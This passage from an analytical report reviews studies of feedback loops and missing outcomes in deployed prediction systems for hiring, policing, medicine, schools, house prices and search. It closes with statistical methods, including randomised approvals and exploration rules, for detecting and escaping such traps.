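|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Greedy model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

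Recruiters selected about 214 Black or Hispanic applicants for the 2,275 interviews in the test period. The greedy model would have selected about 96 and the exploring model about 553. The company would need about ten interviews per hire with its recruiters, three with the greedy model and four with the exploring model. The exploring model needs slightly more interviews per hire than the greedy model, probably because it uses some of them to gather information.

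The exploring model is not programmed to increase diversity, and it can favor applicants for any unusual characteristic. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from its data, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%, because the model no longer had data identifying these applicants as members of the largest group and gave more weight to their less common education and work histories.

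### Three ways to estimate who would have been hired

Li and colleagues evaluated these models on past data, so no applicant got an interview because of them. Because the data had selective labels, they estimated the models' success in three ways, each with different assumptions.

The simplest comparison uses only the applicants who were interviewed. The researchers trained another model to imitate the recruiters, then checked which interviewees each model would have ranked in the top half. The company had hired 16.6% of those whom only the exploring model ranked there, compared with 6.3% of those whom only the recruiter-imitating model did. Where the exploring and greedy models disagreed, the company had hired 10.7% of the exploring model's picks and 8.2% of the greedy model's. But this comparison would be unfair to the recruiters if their main skill was rejecting weak candidates, because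 the applicants they rejected were never interviewed.

The second approach, which produced the estimates of 32% and 27%, uses inverse propensity weighting to extend the comparison to all applicants. If recruiters interviewed 2% of applicants with a certain kind of résumé, each of those interviewees stands in for 50 similar applicants, and the researchers weight the outcome by 50. The method assumes that recruiters had no useful information missing from the data, which is plausible here because they never met the applicants and saw little beyond the standardised details in the company's software. It also requires every kind of applicant the models choose to have had some chance of an interview. Li and colleagues found no one among the models' choices with an estimated chance of zero.

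The study depends heavily on human inconsistency. Recruiters interviewed some applicants whom the greedy model would have passed over, and those applicants' outcomes made it possible to evaluate the alternatives. If the greedy model had made the decisions, there would have been far fewer such outcomes.

Finally, Li and colleagues used the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th, so some people got an interview only because they were lucky with their recruiter. Among these marginal interviewees, the company hired an estimated 8.5% of those whom the exploring model scored above the median and 6.3% of those below it. For the greedy model, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%. Both differences could be due to chance, so they support the other results only weakly. The random assignment was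 more useful for checking the reweighting. If recruiters could recognise talent not recorded in the data, the strictest ones should have picked the best interviewees, but the people they passed were no more likely to be hired than those passed by lenient recruiters.

All three approaches measure quality by the company's own hiring decisions, so a model trained on those decisions would learn the interviewers' prejudices along with their good judgement. Job performance ratings exist for too few people to be conclusive, but in a sample of 180, the applicants whom recruiters favoured were, if anything, less likely to get a top rating.

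### One vendor, many employers

When one company rejects a good applicant, the damage is usually limited because another company may hire them. This protection is weaker when many employers use the same screening tool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers, all screened by the vendor pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022.

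Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model recommends applicants who score above 0.5, and the employer is unlikely to consider the other 42%.

This training method resembles learning from selective labels, because the examples of good employees can only come from people the employer hired. If the employer later retrained the model on staff hired through the tool, the old model would have partly determined the new model's training data. The study did not examine retraining.

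An applicant's game results also stay on file for 330 days and count towards every application in that time. Of the models, 42 served more than one employer, so the same applicant would get the same score from each. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the figure would be about 3%. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten, 4%, or only about 21 people, got no recommendation, while the same calculation gives less than 0.02%. Frequent applicants may choose more selective positions, but Bommasani and colleagues also found that more people than expected were rejected from every position they applied to when they used each position's own rejection rate.

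For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an earlier experiment in which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants rejected everywhere was what one would expect if the companies had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of such rejections in their own data may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

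The comparison is weaker than it looks because the invented applications were designed to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ. If some people are unsuitable for most of the jobs they apply for, employers who judge accurately would tend to reject them repeatedly even without a shared tool. The study has no measure of applicants' quality, so we cannot tell how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

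It does show that applying to more positions would have helped. The researchers had pymetrics score 939 people with 495 of its models, and every person got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. With a more realistic choice of positions, people would have had to apply to 25 to bring their chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

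The study also found larger racial differences at some positions than across all positions combined. American regulators look more closely at a selection process if it passes one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which is well within that limit. But the rate for Black applicants fell below the limit at 10.6% of positions, and the rate for Asian applicants did so at 5.3%, by a statistically significant margin. At those positions, recommending both groups at the highest group's rate would have advanced about 40,000 more applications.

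Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary for general readers, concludes that such tools increase racial bias. The researchers' data don't establish an increase, because they don't show how the same employers would have chosen without the tool.

A shared hiring tool could also make mistaken beliefs about applicants harder to correct. If employers judge applicants separately, someone undervalued by one may succeed at another, and that success will show in the person's work history or the second employer's records. If both employers reject the person because they rely on the same model, neither gets that evidence.

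### Whether the mistakes lasted for years

To show that a firm was trapped, a study would have to follow the firm through repeated retraining and establish that a better policy existed all along. None of these studies does both, so they provide evidence that the conditions for a trap existed, but not that a firm stayed trapped for years.

Kozodoi and colleagues come closest to a long enough series of retrained models, but only in a simulation. The simulated lender retrained its model 500 times, each time on all the loans it had accepted so far. The model gradually improved but never caught up with one trained on all applicants' outcomes. The applicants it rated safest had a default rate on average 6 percentage points higher than those the other model rated safest. Tests on accepted borrowers gave an estimate of 1.4% for that rate, when it was 21%. The real data from Spain include no comparable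 series of retrained models.

In the hiring study, the greedy model excluded many Black and Hispanic applicants, but the estimates do not show that this hurt the company during the 16-month test. The exploring model's yield was lower overall, though about equal to the greedy model's by the end. Neither model showed signs of learning, partly because each could learn only from applicants whom the recruiters had also interviewed. If a model selected 50 theatre graduates and the recruiters had interviewed five of them, it could learn from only those five.

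Li and colleagues therefore simulated a larger change, in which Black applicants improved during 2018 until the company would have hired every one it interviewed. The exploring model soon chose almost only Black applicants to interview. The greedy model also detected the improvement, but much later, so its mistake was not permanent. However, an improvement this large is unusually easy to detect once the company interviews even a few people from the group.

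The recruiters had been choosing interviewees for more than three years, and they were further from the best available policy than either model. But a model trained on the company's existing interview records could already do better than the recruiters, so missing outcomes did not keep the company from improving.

The South African lender is the best candidate for a real trap. It had operated for over 20 years, and only an experiment revealed that some of the applicants it rejected would have been profitable. But its branch managers' pay depended partly on loan performance, which could have made them too cautious even with complete information.

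That experiment also found that a single refusal can affect the data available to later lenders. Two years later, applicants the program had selected for approval were 7 percentage points more likely to have a credit score than those it had not selected, and having a score made this lender 19% more likely to approve an application. The lender merged with a bank in 2005 before it could apply the results, so we don't know whether it would have relaxed its rules and kept them relaxed.

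## Studies of policing, medical, school and pricing systems in use

The lending and hiring studies dealt mainly with missing outcomes. Police forces, hospitals and schools that act on a prediction can also change the outcomes they record. Retraining tends to preserve the policy when acting on a prediction makes it more likely to come true, and to undo the policy when acting on it makes it less likely to. Undoing the policy does harm if it was working.

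### What patrols did in PredPol's boxes

In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) studied a large American police force that used PredPol, the commercial system that Lum and Isaac simulated for Oakland. PredPol divided the force's territory into squares 500 feet across. Before each shift, it marked the 24 squares in each district that had the highest predicted crime, and officers were supposed to patrol these squares when they had no calls to answer.

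Boxes have more crime than other squares to begin with, so comparing the two would be misleading. Jabri instead used a change that the force made on 20 November 2019. Until then, the day-shift predictions were based on assaults, robberies, vehicle thefts, burglaries from cars and reports of gunfire. The force then added burglaries of homes and businesses, which changed the boxes that officers received, but PredPol kept computing the old set in the background. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers received before the change with boxes they would have received after it under the old settings. She also adjusted for each square's usual and recent crime.

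In the table, one "box" means one square during one shift.

| Recorded incidents per 1,000 boxes | Average | Estimated effect of sending officers there |
|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crimes | 9.3 | −2.9 |
| The same crimes, counting the eight surrounding squares too | 25.3 | −4.8 |
| Calls reporting gunfire | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| Traffic incidents | 1.7 | +0.8 |

A district with 24 boxes needs about six weeks of day shifts to reach 1,000, so the patrols prevented roughly three serious crimes per district in that time. Crime did not rise in the surrounding squares, which suggests that offenders did not just move next door. The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for serious crime runs from almost no reduction to about six fewer crimes, and the rise in traffic incidents could be due to chance. Jabri also compared squares that only just made the list with squares that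 only just missed it, and found a larger fall of five crimes per 1,000 boxes. For that comparison she had to reconstruct PredPol's risk scores with a neural network.

She had no data on where officers went, so her figures measure the effect of telling them to patrol a square. The increase in gunfire calls suggests they did spend time there. Officers may have heard the shots themselves, or residents may have been more willing to call when police were nearby.

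The patrols also widened some racial disparities. The disparity in arrests for serious violent crime grew because arrests of white people fell by about 0.3 per 1,000 boxes, while arrests of Black people showed no clear change. This difference was statistically clear only when Jabri included the surrounding squares. In traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion, arrests of Black people appeared to rise. She found no clear disparity in the effect on arrests for serious property crime.

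### How the type of crime sets the direction of the loop

Each recorded incident raises PredPol's prediction for its square, so when patrols deter burglary, later predictions there fall and PredPol eventually directs officers elsewhere. Patrols that uncover traffic offences would raise later predictions if a force used those offences as input, but this force did not. As Jabri points out, the direction of the loop depends on the types of crime in the data.

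By her estimates, patrols reduced recorded serious crimes by about 2.9 per 1,000 boxes and increased gunfire calls by about 0.6, a net reduction of roughly 2.3 incidents. The true net figure may differ, because the serious crimes include burglaries of homes and businesses, which were not used to choose the old boxes. In this force, the loop probably did more to move patrols elsewhere than to keep them in place. A system trained only on gunfire calls would do more to keep them in place, because patrols increased those calls.

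The Oakland simulation assumed that police would record 20% more crime in flagged squares. Jabri found that serious crime in flagged squares was about 31% lower, but traffic incidents were about 47% higher. Drug offences, which the simulation used, are probably more like traffic offences, because police find many of them only by looking. The assumption may therefore be reasonable for drug crime and wrong for burglary.

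Most squares did not stay on PredPol's old list for long. Over about nine months, 1,924 squares appeared on it at least once. Nearly half of them appeared on fewer than six day shifts, and about 6% on more than 100. Those 120 or so squares may have kept appearing because crime there was persistently high or because earlier patrols had added to their records, and a count of appearances doesn't show which.

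Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler's randomised trial in Los Angeles (2018) tested whether predictive policing leads to more racially biased arrests than another way of allocating patrols. Random assignment avoids a weakness in Jabri's design, where something else could have changed in November 2019. But the trial measures only the effect of switching methods. Suppose both methods send officers to the same neighbourhoods, and their presence raises the Black share of arrests there from 50% to 60%. The share would be 60% under both methods, so the trial would show no difference, while Jabri's comparison would detect the rise. Her study does not show, however, whether the force would have made less biased arrests with another method.

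A trial can also miss bias that builds up slowly in the records. If both methods use the same crime database, arrests and incidents recorded under one method will influence where the other sends officers, so any such bias would affect both sides of the comparison.

### Clinical predictions that confirm themselves

Doctors sometimes withhold a treatment from patients with a poor outlook because it is scarce or burdensome, or because they expect it to fail. A prediction of a poor outcome can then help cause that outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a model can harm patients while its accuracy score stays the same or improves.

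In one example, a hospital wants to reduce overtreatment of patients with end-stage cancer, so it gives radiotherapy only to those predicted to survive longest by a model. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, but their tumours respond better to radiation. The hospital therefore withholds radiotherapy from the patients who would benefit most.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of that group survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive that long with radiotherapy and 20% without it. The hospital used to treat everyone, but now treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 50%.

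| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Survival with fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Survival overall | 50% | 40% |
| Model's ranking accuracy | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Ranking accuracy here is the chance that the model rates a survivor above a patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises because the two groups' outcomes have moved further apart. A hospital that monitored only this score would conclude that the model works better in practice than in testing. In simulated data, van Amsterdam and colleagues found increases of more than 0.1 in cases where using the model harmed patients, without assuming extreme treatment effects.

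Checking the model's calibration instead would reveal the change. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20% did. The usual response to poor calibration is to refit the model to recent data. The refitted model predicts 20%, which matches the records, and the hospital continues to deny these patients treatment. The hospital is now trapped because it no longer treats anyone with a fast-growing tumour, so its new records contain no evidence that treatment would help.

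*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance, so they don't receive it and they die. After retraining, the model predicts 0%. If ECMO later improves enough to help these patients, the hospital's data won't show it. Both medical examples are hypothetical, and neither paper reports data from patients.

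### When a change in accuracy means harm

Higher accuracy after deployment is sometimes a good sign. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when this is true in a simple setting where a model divides patients into two groups. The hospital used to treat either everyone or nobody, and now treats only one group. Only the group whose treatment changed can have different outcomes, so the change in ranking accuracy shows whether that group did better or worse.

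| Patients treated under the model | Earlier practice | If ranking accuracy rises | If ranking accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with a good outlook | Treat nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The last row covers many warning systems. If an alert prompts effective treatment for high-risk patients, their outcomes become more like everyone else's, and the model's predictions separate the groups less well. A hospital might then withdraw a useful model because its accuracy had fallen. The table assumes that the mix of patients stays the same and that nothing else affects their outcomes. In a real hospital, better general care or chance could also change the model's measured accuracy.

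Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, either it has not changed anyone's treatment or the changes have not affected the outcome it predicts. They conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions. This conclusion is too strong for cases like their own radiotherapy example, where the hospital wanted to spare patients the side effects. If survival stays the same after the hospital withdraws the treatment, the model remains calibrated and the patients are better off.

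### Measured accuracy of sepsis models in hospitals

Field data on this problem come mainly from models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The most useful comparison would measure a model's accuracy in the same way before and after deployment, but *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a systematic review of models in use, notes that most groups did not do this. Ranking accuracy ranged from 0.63 to 0.97 in studies done before deployment, and a study done afterwards reported 0.95.

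One model did perform much as it had in testing. *Development and validation of a machine learning model* covers three weeks of use in five hospitals, with 1,896 patients, of whom 98 had sepsis. The model flagged 91% of the patients with sepsis and 6% of the others. However, the study was too small to show much about feedback. If alerts had prevented a tenth of the sepsis cases the model flagged, the flagged share of the remaining cases would have fallen only to about 90%. With 98 cases, the measured share could easily be off by five points or more.

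A widely used commercial model did much worse. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises an outside evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model had a ranking accuracy of 0.63 and flagged only 33% of sepsis cases. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a model with low figures like these isn't necessarily harmful, because successful treatment also makes outcomes harder to predict. But successful treatment probably doesn't fully explain these figures. If the model would have flagged 80 of every 100 cases had nobody acted on its alerts, doctors would have had to prevent about 70 of those 80 to bring the measured share down to 33%.

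Clinicians' actions can also inflate a model's accuracy. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood test, a prediction made after the order may partly reflect the doctor's suspicion. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* checks for this by counting only predictions made before certain actions. Under one definition of sepsis, excluding predictions made after the first order for a lactic acid test lowered ranking accuracy to 0.75, but excluding those made after orders for blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics did not lower it. The size of the effect therefore depends on which action counts as the start of suspicion.

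Patients' outcomes would be better evidence, but a model's contribution to them is hard to isolate. The same summary describes a study of another alert system, TREWS, covering 6,877 patients with sepsis in five hospitals. When staff confirmed the alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment for differences between patients. The study did not randomize response times, so staff may have responded faster to patients who were easier to save. If the alerts did save lives, these patients' records could mislead later models, as in the hospital simulations.

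### Dropout labels in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System for its middle schools. The system estimated each student's chance of graduating from high school on time and sorted students into low, moderate and high risk. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used the system's records to test whether these labels affected graduation.

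The system labelled students high-risk if their predicted chance of graduating was below about 75.5%, and low-risk if it was above about 81.5%. Students just above and just below a cut-off were nearly identical apart from their labels. Among 1,888 students near the lower cut-off, those labelled high-risk were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate on time than those labelled moderate-risk (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Near the upper cut-off, students labelled moderate-risk were 2.2 points more likely to graduate on time than those labelled low-risk (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.1).

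The label may therefore have helped students or made no difference. It is unlikely to have done serious harm, since the first interval excludes a fall of more than two points. This is evidence against a strong version of the self-fulfilling loop in the imagined schools, where a prediction of dropout led to less support. But the comparison covers only students near the cut-offs, and the label could have affected students with very low scores differently.

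Two earlier randomised trials of similar systems also found little effect. According to Perdomo and colleagues, a trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 students found a small reduction in chronic absence after a year but no change in suspensions or low grades. The other trial, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results.

If the labels did help, retraining could have undone some of the benefit. Suppose a student would have a 74% chance of graduating without the high-risk label and a 79% chance with it. A model retrained on similar students who had the label would predict 79%, so it would move the next student like this out of the high-risk category. Adjusting for the help students received would avoid this mistake, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores.

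The system's measured ranking accuracy was lower than first expected, at 0.80 for students who had since reached graduation age compared with 0.86 in an initial analysis. If the risk labels helped students graduate, that could explain part of the gap, as in the last row of the table for clinical models. But a rough calculation from the graduation rates in the three risk categories indicates that this effect would account for less than half of the gap, even if the labels worked as well as estimated.

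The scores also understated students' chances of graduating, by different amounts for different groups. Among students whose actual graduation rate was about 80%, the predicted chance was around 35% for white students and 60% for others. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would have put white students ahead of equally at-risk students from other groups. An effect of a few percentage points from the labels cannot explain errors this large, so most of the disparity must have another source.

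Retraining improves the ranking of individual students, but it can't show whether schools should rank individual students at all. Perdomo and colleagues argue that choosing students by the characteristics of their schools and districts would raise graduation just as much and cost less. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that choosing students this way would also be more practical. The researchers did not try the approach in schools, and they caution against applying their findings to places with a very different social and geographic make-up, such as New York City.

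### House prices that follow their estimates

Zillow, an American property website, publishes an automatic estimate of a home's value called the Zestimate. Sellers may use it to set their asking price and buyers to decide what to offer, and the sale then becomes data for later estimates. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, measured the Zestimate's effect on listings and sales using updates to Zillow's algorithm, which can change a home's Zestimate when nothing about the home has changed. They found significant effects on both. They also found that Zillow quickly revised its estimates for a home and comparable homes after a listing or sale.

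Both halves of the loop therefore exist, but errors need not last. In simulations by Fu and colleagues, disturbances to the market faded. For example, suppose a home is worth $300,000, Zillow estimates $320,000, and the sale price moves 30% of the way from the true value to the estimate. The home sells for $306,000. If that price becomes the estimate for an identical home next door, the second home sells for $301,800. Each sale removes 70% of the remaining error, so the error shrinks towards zero. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that weak feedback of this kind leads to a single stable point, which here is the true value.

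The same feedback makes the estimate look more accurate than it is. Zillow's estimate was $20,000 too high, but it differed from the first sale price by only $14,000. Feedback would also amplify a small, persistent bias in sale prices. If sellers always got an extra 1% of the home's value, estimates and prices would settle about 1.4% above that value, because each sale would raise the estimate for the next.

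Zillow's home price estimate, the Zestimate, is much closer to the sale price when it includes the seller's asking price. Legally Sociable's *It might not matter how wrong Zillow’s price estimates are* (2024), a blog post, reports that in Austin about 94% of listed homes sell for within 10% of the latest Zestimate. Zillow also keeps an unpublished estimate that ignores the listing, and only about 66% of homes sell for within 10% of that one. The asking price contains information about the home, such as a new kitchen, so we can't attribute the whole difference to feedback. But when sellers consult the Zestimate to set their asking price, the updated Zestimate is partly based on Zillow's own earlier estimate.

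*Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* reports that the Zestimate tends to be more accurate in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. If sellers in both rely on it equally, its larger errors in poor neighbourhoods would distort prices more there.

### Clicks that follow search rankings

People click on search results partly because of where the results appear. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this effect without access to the search engines' systems. More than 80 volunteers installed a browser extension that sometimes rearranged their results, choosing an arrangement at random for each search. Over five months, it recorded about 57,000 searches on Google and Bing.

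| Change to Google's results | Fall in clicks on the original top result |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | 42% |
| Moved down two places | More than 50% |
| Moved down, with adverts or shopping boxes added | 66% |

The last figure covers only searches where Google normally shows such boxes. Position appeared to have a larger effect on Bing, though the volunteers used Bing too rarely for a precise estimate. The effect was also larger for searches with many possible results.

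The researchers designed the experiment with an antitrust case in mind. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting rival shopping services and promoting its own. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use the experiment's figures to measure performative power, which is how far a platform can change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm.

An effect of this size could trap a search engine that learned from clicks without correcting for position. If a page receives 42% fewer clicks in second place than it would in first, the second result has to be about 1.7 times as attractive as the first to receive more clicks. An engine that ranked pages by raw clicks would keep a better page in second place if its advantage was smaller than that. Researchers have long known about this bias and have developed ways to correct click data for it, so the calculation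 applies to an engine that ignores position and does not describe how Google ranks pages.

The experiment also measured only the volunteers' immediate response. They could not tell which searches the extension had changed, so they had no reason to stop trusting the top result. If a search engine consistently put worse pages first, users might learn to look further down, which would shrink the effect.

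### One turn of the loop and many

In a complete feedback loop, people's responses to a prediction change an outcome, and the changed outcome alters later predictions. The field studies measured the first of these effects much more often than the second.

| System | Did predictions change outcomes? | Did the changed outcomes alter later predictions? |
|---|---|---|
| PredPol | Yes, in a direction that depended on the crime | Implied by its formula, but not measured |
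| Sepsis models | Unclear | Not measured |
| Wisconsin's warning system | Possibly, towards more graduation | Not measured |
| Zestimate | Yes | Yes, but with many rounds only in simulation |
| Google search | Yes, for clicks | Not measured |

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on performative prediction, points out that the effects of a feedback loop may not be visible until a model has been in use for some time. The delay varies widely. Wisconsin trained a new model every year, but only on students whose graduation outcomes were already known. The 2020–21 model for eighth-graders used students who were in eighth grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16. The earliest available scores date from 2013–14, so they could have affected only three of those five year groups. On the same schedule, the first model trained entirely on students with scores would have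 been the one for 2022–23, around the time the system ended. Despite annual retraining, the system therefore completed little more than one full feedback cycle in eleven years of use.

An effect measured over one turn of a feedback loop can sometimes be extrapolated to many turns, as in the calculation for house prices, but only if people keep responding in the same way. Doctors may stop following alerts that are often wrong, and sellers may rely more on an estimate that has served their neighbours well. A threshold can also cause a sudden change that no one would expect from a small measured effect.

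PredPol is a better candidate for a long-term study because it produces new predictions for every shift. Jabri's data run from March 2018 to March 2020 and include the location of each box, the crimes that PredPol used as input and the boxes that officers never received. She estimated what happened in a square during the shift when it was a box. The same records could help show whether sending officers to a square made it more or less likely to become a box again weeks or months later.

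## Methods for finding and leaving a trap

PredPol's records are useful for studying feedback because they include boxes that officers never received. Most organisations record only what happened under the policy they used, and no test on such records can rule out a trap. Suppose two lenders each stopped lending to group B after it had repaid seven of ten loans. B's true repayment rate is 70% at one lender and 90% at the other. Their records look the same, so any accuracy measure calculated from them is the same. To tell the two situations apart, a lender needs outcomes for people its policy would refuse. If its predictions change behaviour, it also needs outcomes under different predictions.

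### Approving a few refused applicants at random

The most direct test for a trap caused by missing data is to approve a random sample of the people the policy would refuse, as the lenders in Spain and South Africa did. The sample size depends on how small a mistake the lender wants to find. Suppose the lender makes 80 trial loans to group B and decides that B is profitable if at least 70 borrowers repay. A group that repays 90% of the time passes 83% of the time, and a group exactly at the 80% break-even point passes 6% of the time. On average, the trial earns 40 if 90% repay and loses 40 if 70% repay.

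The test becomes expensive if the lender doesn't know which group it misjudged. If B makes up 5% of all refused applicants, the lender has to approve about 1,600 of them at random to include 80 from B. If half of the other 1,520 repay, the lender loses an average of 1.5 on each of the 1,520, or 2,280 in total. The average result would also look bad, so the lender has to examine groups separately to find the one it misjudged.

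If a lender records each applicant's probability of approval, it can use a random sample to evaluate any other policy, including policies it has never used. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply, and the lender approves everyone in A and a random 5% of B. In A, 850 repay, and in B, 45 of the 50 borrowers do. Each loan to B represents 20 applicants, so the profit of 25 on those loans implies a profit of 500 from lending to all of B, with a standard error of about 210. Ensign and colleagues point out that survey statisticians have weighted samples this way since Horvitz and Thompson proposed it in 1952.

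Recording each applicant's probability of approval takes little effort, but weights based on these probabilities work only if the probabilities are above zero. A fixed threshold gives every refused applicant a probability of zero, and no weight can make up for outcomes that were never observed. In simulations by Valdrighi and colleagues, a method that combines such weights with predicted outcomes diverged when the lender used a threshold, possibly for this reason.

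### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

An organisation that won't randomise approvals may already assign cases to staff at random, as the employer in the hiring study did. Suppose two loan officers each receive 1,000 similar applicants. The strict officer approves 500, of whom 450 (90%) repay. The lenient officer approves 600, of whom 537 (89.5%) repay. The lenient officer's repayment rate is slightly lower, but the extra 100 loans result in 87 extra repayments. That is well above break-even, so the strict officer is refusing profitable customers.

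This comparison requires no new experiment, but it needs a lot of data. The standard error of the 87% is about 10 percentage points, and reducing it to two points would take about 25,000 applicants per officer. The calculation also assumes that the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would. If each approves some applicants the other would refuse, the extra loans don't correspond to any identifiable set of applicants. The method covers only people on whom the officers disagree, so it can't detect the original lender's mistake if every officer refuses group B or a single model makes all the decisions.

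### Estimating the strength of feedback from two retrainings

Performative effects call for a different test, because the records may already be complete. Hardt proves that two consecutive retrainings can reveal the strength of the feedback if outcomes respond to predictions in a straight line. The school whose dropout rate is 0.2 + 0.5*p* is a simple case. It starts by predicting 0, then retrains and predicts 0.2, then 0.3. The strength is the ratio of the two changes:

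(0.3 − 0.2)/(0.2 − 0) = 0.5.

The part of the dropout rate that doesn't depend on the prediction is 0.2 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.2, and the stable point is 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. (If each retraining includes a penalty of δ on large predictions, the school has to multiply the ratio by 1 + δ.) The school could therefore skip the remaining retrainings and go straight to 40%.

The school should not predict 40%, because that is the trap. The squared error is 0.24 at 40%, against 0.20 for a prediction of 0. The estimate is more useful for finding the optimum. Once the school knows the 0.2 and the 0.5, it can calculate the error for any prediction *p*, which is 0.2 + 0.1*p*, and see that the error is lowest when *p* is 0.

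The estimate costs nothing if the school is retraining anyway, but it can fail in several ways:

- A school that has already settled at 40% sees no change from one retraining to the next, so the formula divides zero by zero. It would have to change its prediction deliberately, for example to 30%. Dropout would then fall to 35%, which again gives a strength of 0.5.
- Small cohorts make the estimate useless. With 100 students a year its standard error is about 0.3, and with 10,000 it is about 0.03.
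- Outside events can imitate feedback. If predictions had no effect but a recession raised dropout from 20% to 30%, the school would see the same sequence of 0, 0.2 and 0.3. Hardt shows that the ratio no longer isolates the feedback when conditions change over time.
- A threshold can hide feedback. Consider the school where dropout jumps from 20% to 70% once the predicted risk reaches 50%. Starting from 0, it predicts 20% and then 20% again, and so estimates a strength of zero.

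Hardt also allows the strength to differ between kinds of cases and estimates it separately for each kind whose prediction changes, which requires even more data.

### How many trial loans the lender should make

Collecting the missing outcomes is usually the way to both find and leave a trap caused by missing data. The original lender expects to lose 0.5 on each trial loan to group B but actually earns 0.5 on average. Ten trial loans bring the expected estimate back to 80%, though the actual result depends on luck. The table assumes that the lender adds the trial results to its original seven repayments in ten and resumes lending if the combined rate is at least 80%.

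| Trial loans | Chance of resuming if 90% repay | Chance of resuming if 70% repay | Average gain or loss during the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 15% | 5 |
| 20 | 87% | 11% | 10 |
| 30 | 93% | 8% | 15 |

The last column shows a gain if 90% of borrowers repay and a loss if 70% do. Resuming lending by mistake is the less serious error, since further loans would correct it.

*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) shows when trial loans are worth their cost. It considers applicants who all look alike and a lender that values future profit somewhat less than present profit. The best policy is to lend while the estimated repayment rate is above a threshold, which starts below break-even and rises towards it as the lender observes more outcomes.

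Suppose the original lender knows nothing about B beyond its ten loans, and gives each further applicant from B 1% less weight than the one before, which is roughly like expecting 100 more applicants. The lender could try lending to the next nine applicants from B, stopping at the first default and continuing for good if all nine repay. Given the uncertainty in a rate based on ten loans, the chance that all nine repay is about 10%. The lender would expect to lose 0.9 on the trial and earn 2.0 afterwards, so the plan is worthwhile even on the lender's own pessimistic estimate. Wei's optimal policy does at least as well.

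If each further applicant counts 5% less than the one before, which is like expecting only 20 more applicants, the best policy is to stop lending to B immediately. A lender can therefore reason correctly and still refuse a group that would have been profitable. This is most likely for small groups, because a lender with few future applicants from a group has little to gain from learning about it. Wei also finds that a lender that cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future should always give applicants some chance of approval, however bad their record looks.

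The guarantee by Kilbertus and colleagues also relies on giving every applicant some chance of a loan. However, Wei notes that their objective leaves out the lender's losses during learning.

### Exploring where the model is uncertain

A lender could also use an upper-confidence rule, like the exploring model in the hiring study, and judge each group by the highest plausible estimate of its prospects. This directs exploratory approvals to groups with little data rather than to thousands of people whose prospects the lender already knows.

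For group B, the standard error of a 70% rate from ten loans is about 14 percentage points. Adding 1.96 standard errors raises the estimate to 98%, so the lender resumes lending. If B's true rate is 70%, this upper estimate falls below 80% after about 71 more loans, by which point the lender has lost around 35. If the lender adds only one standard error, it stops after about 11 more loans and loses 5.5, but it is also more likely to stop lending to a good group that has a run of bad luck.

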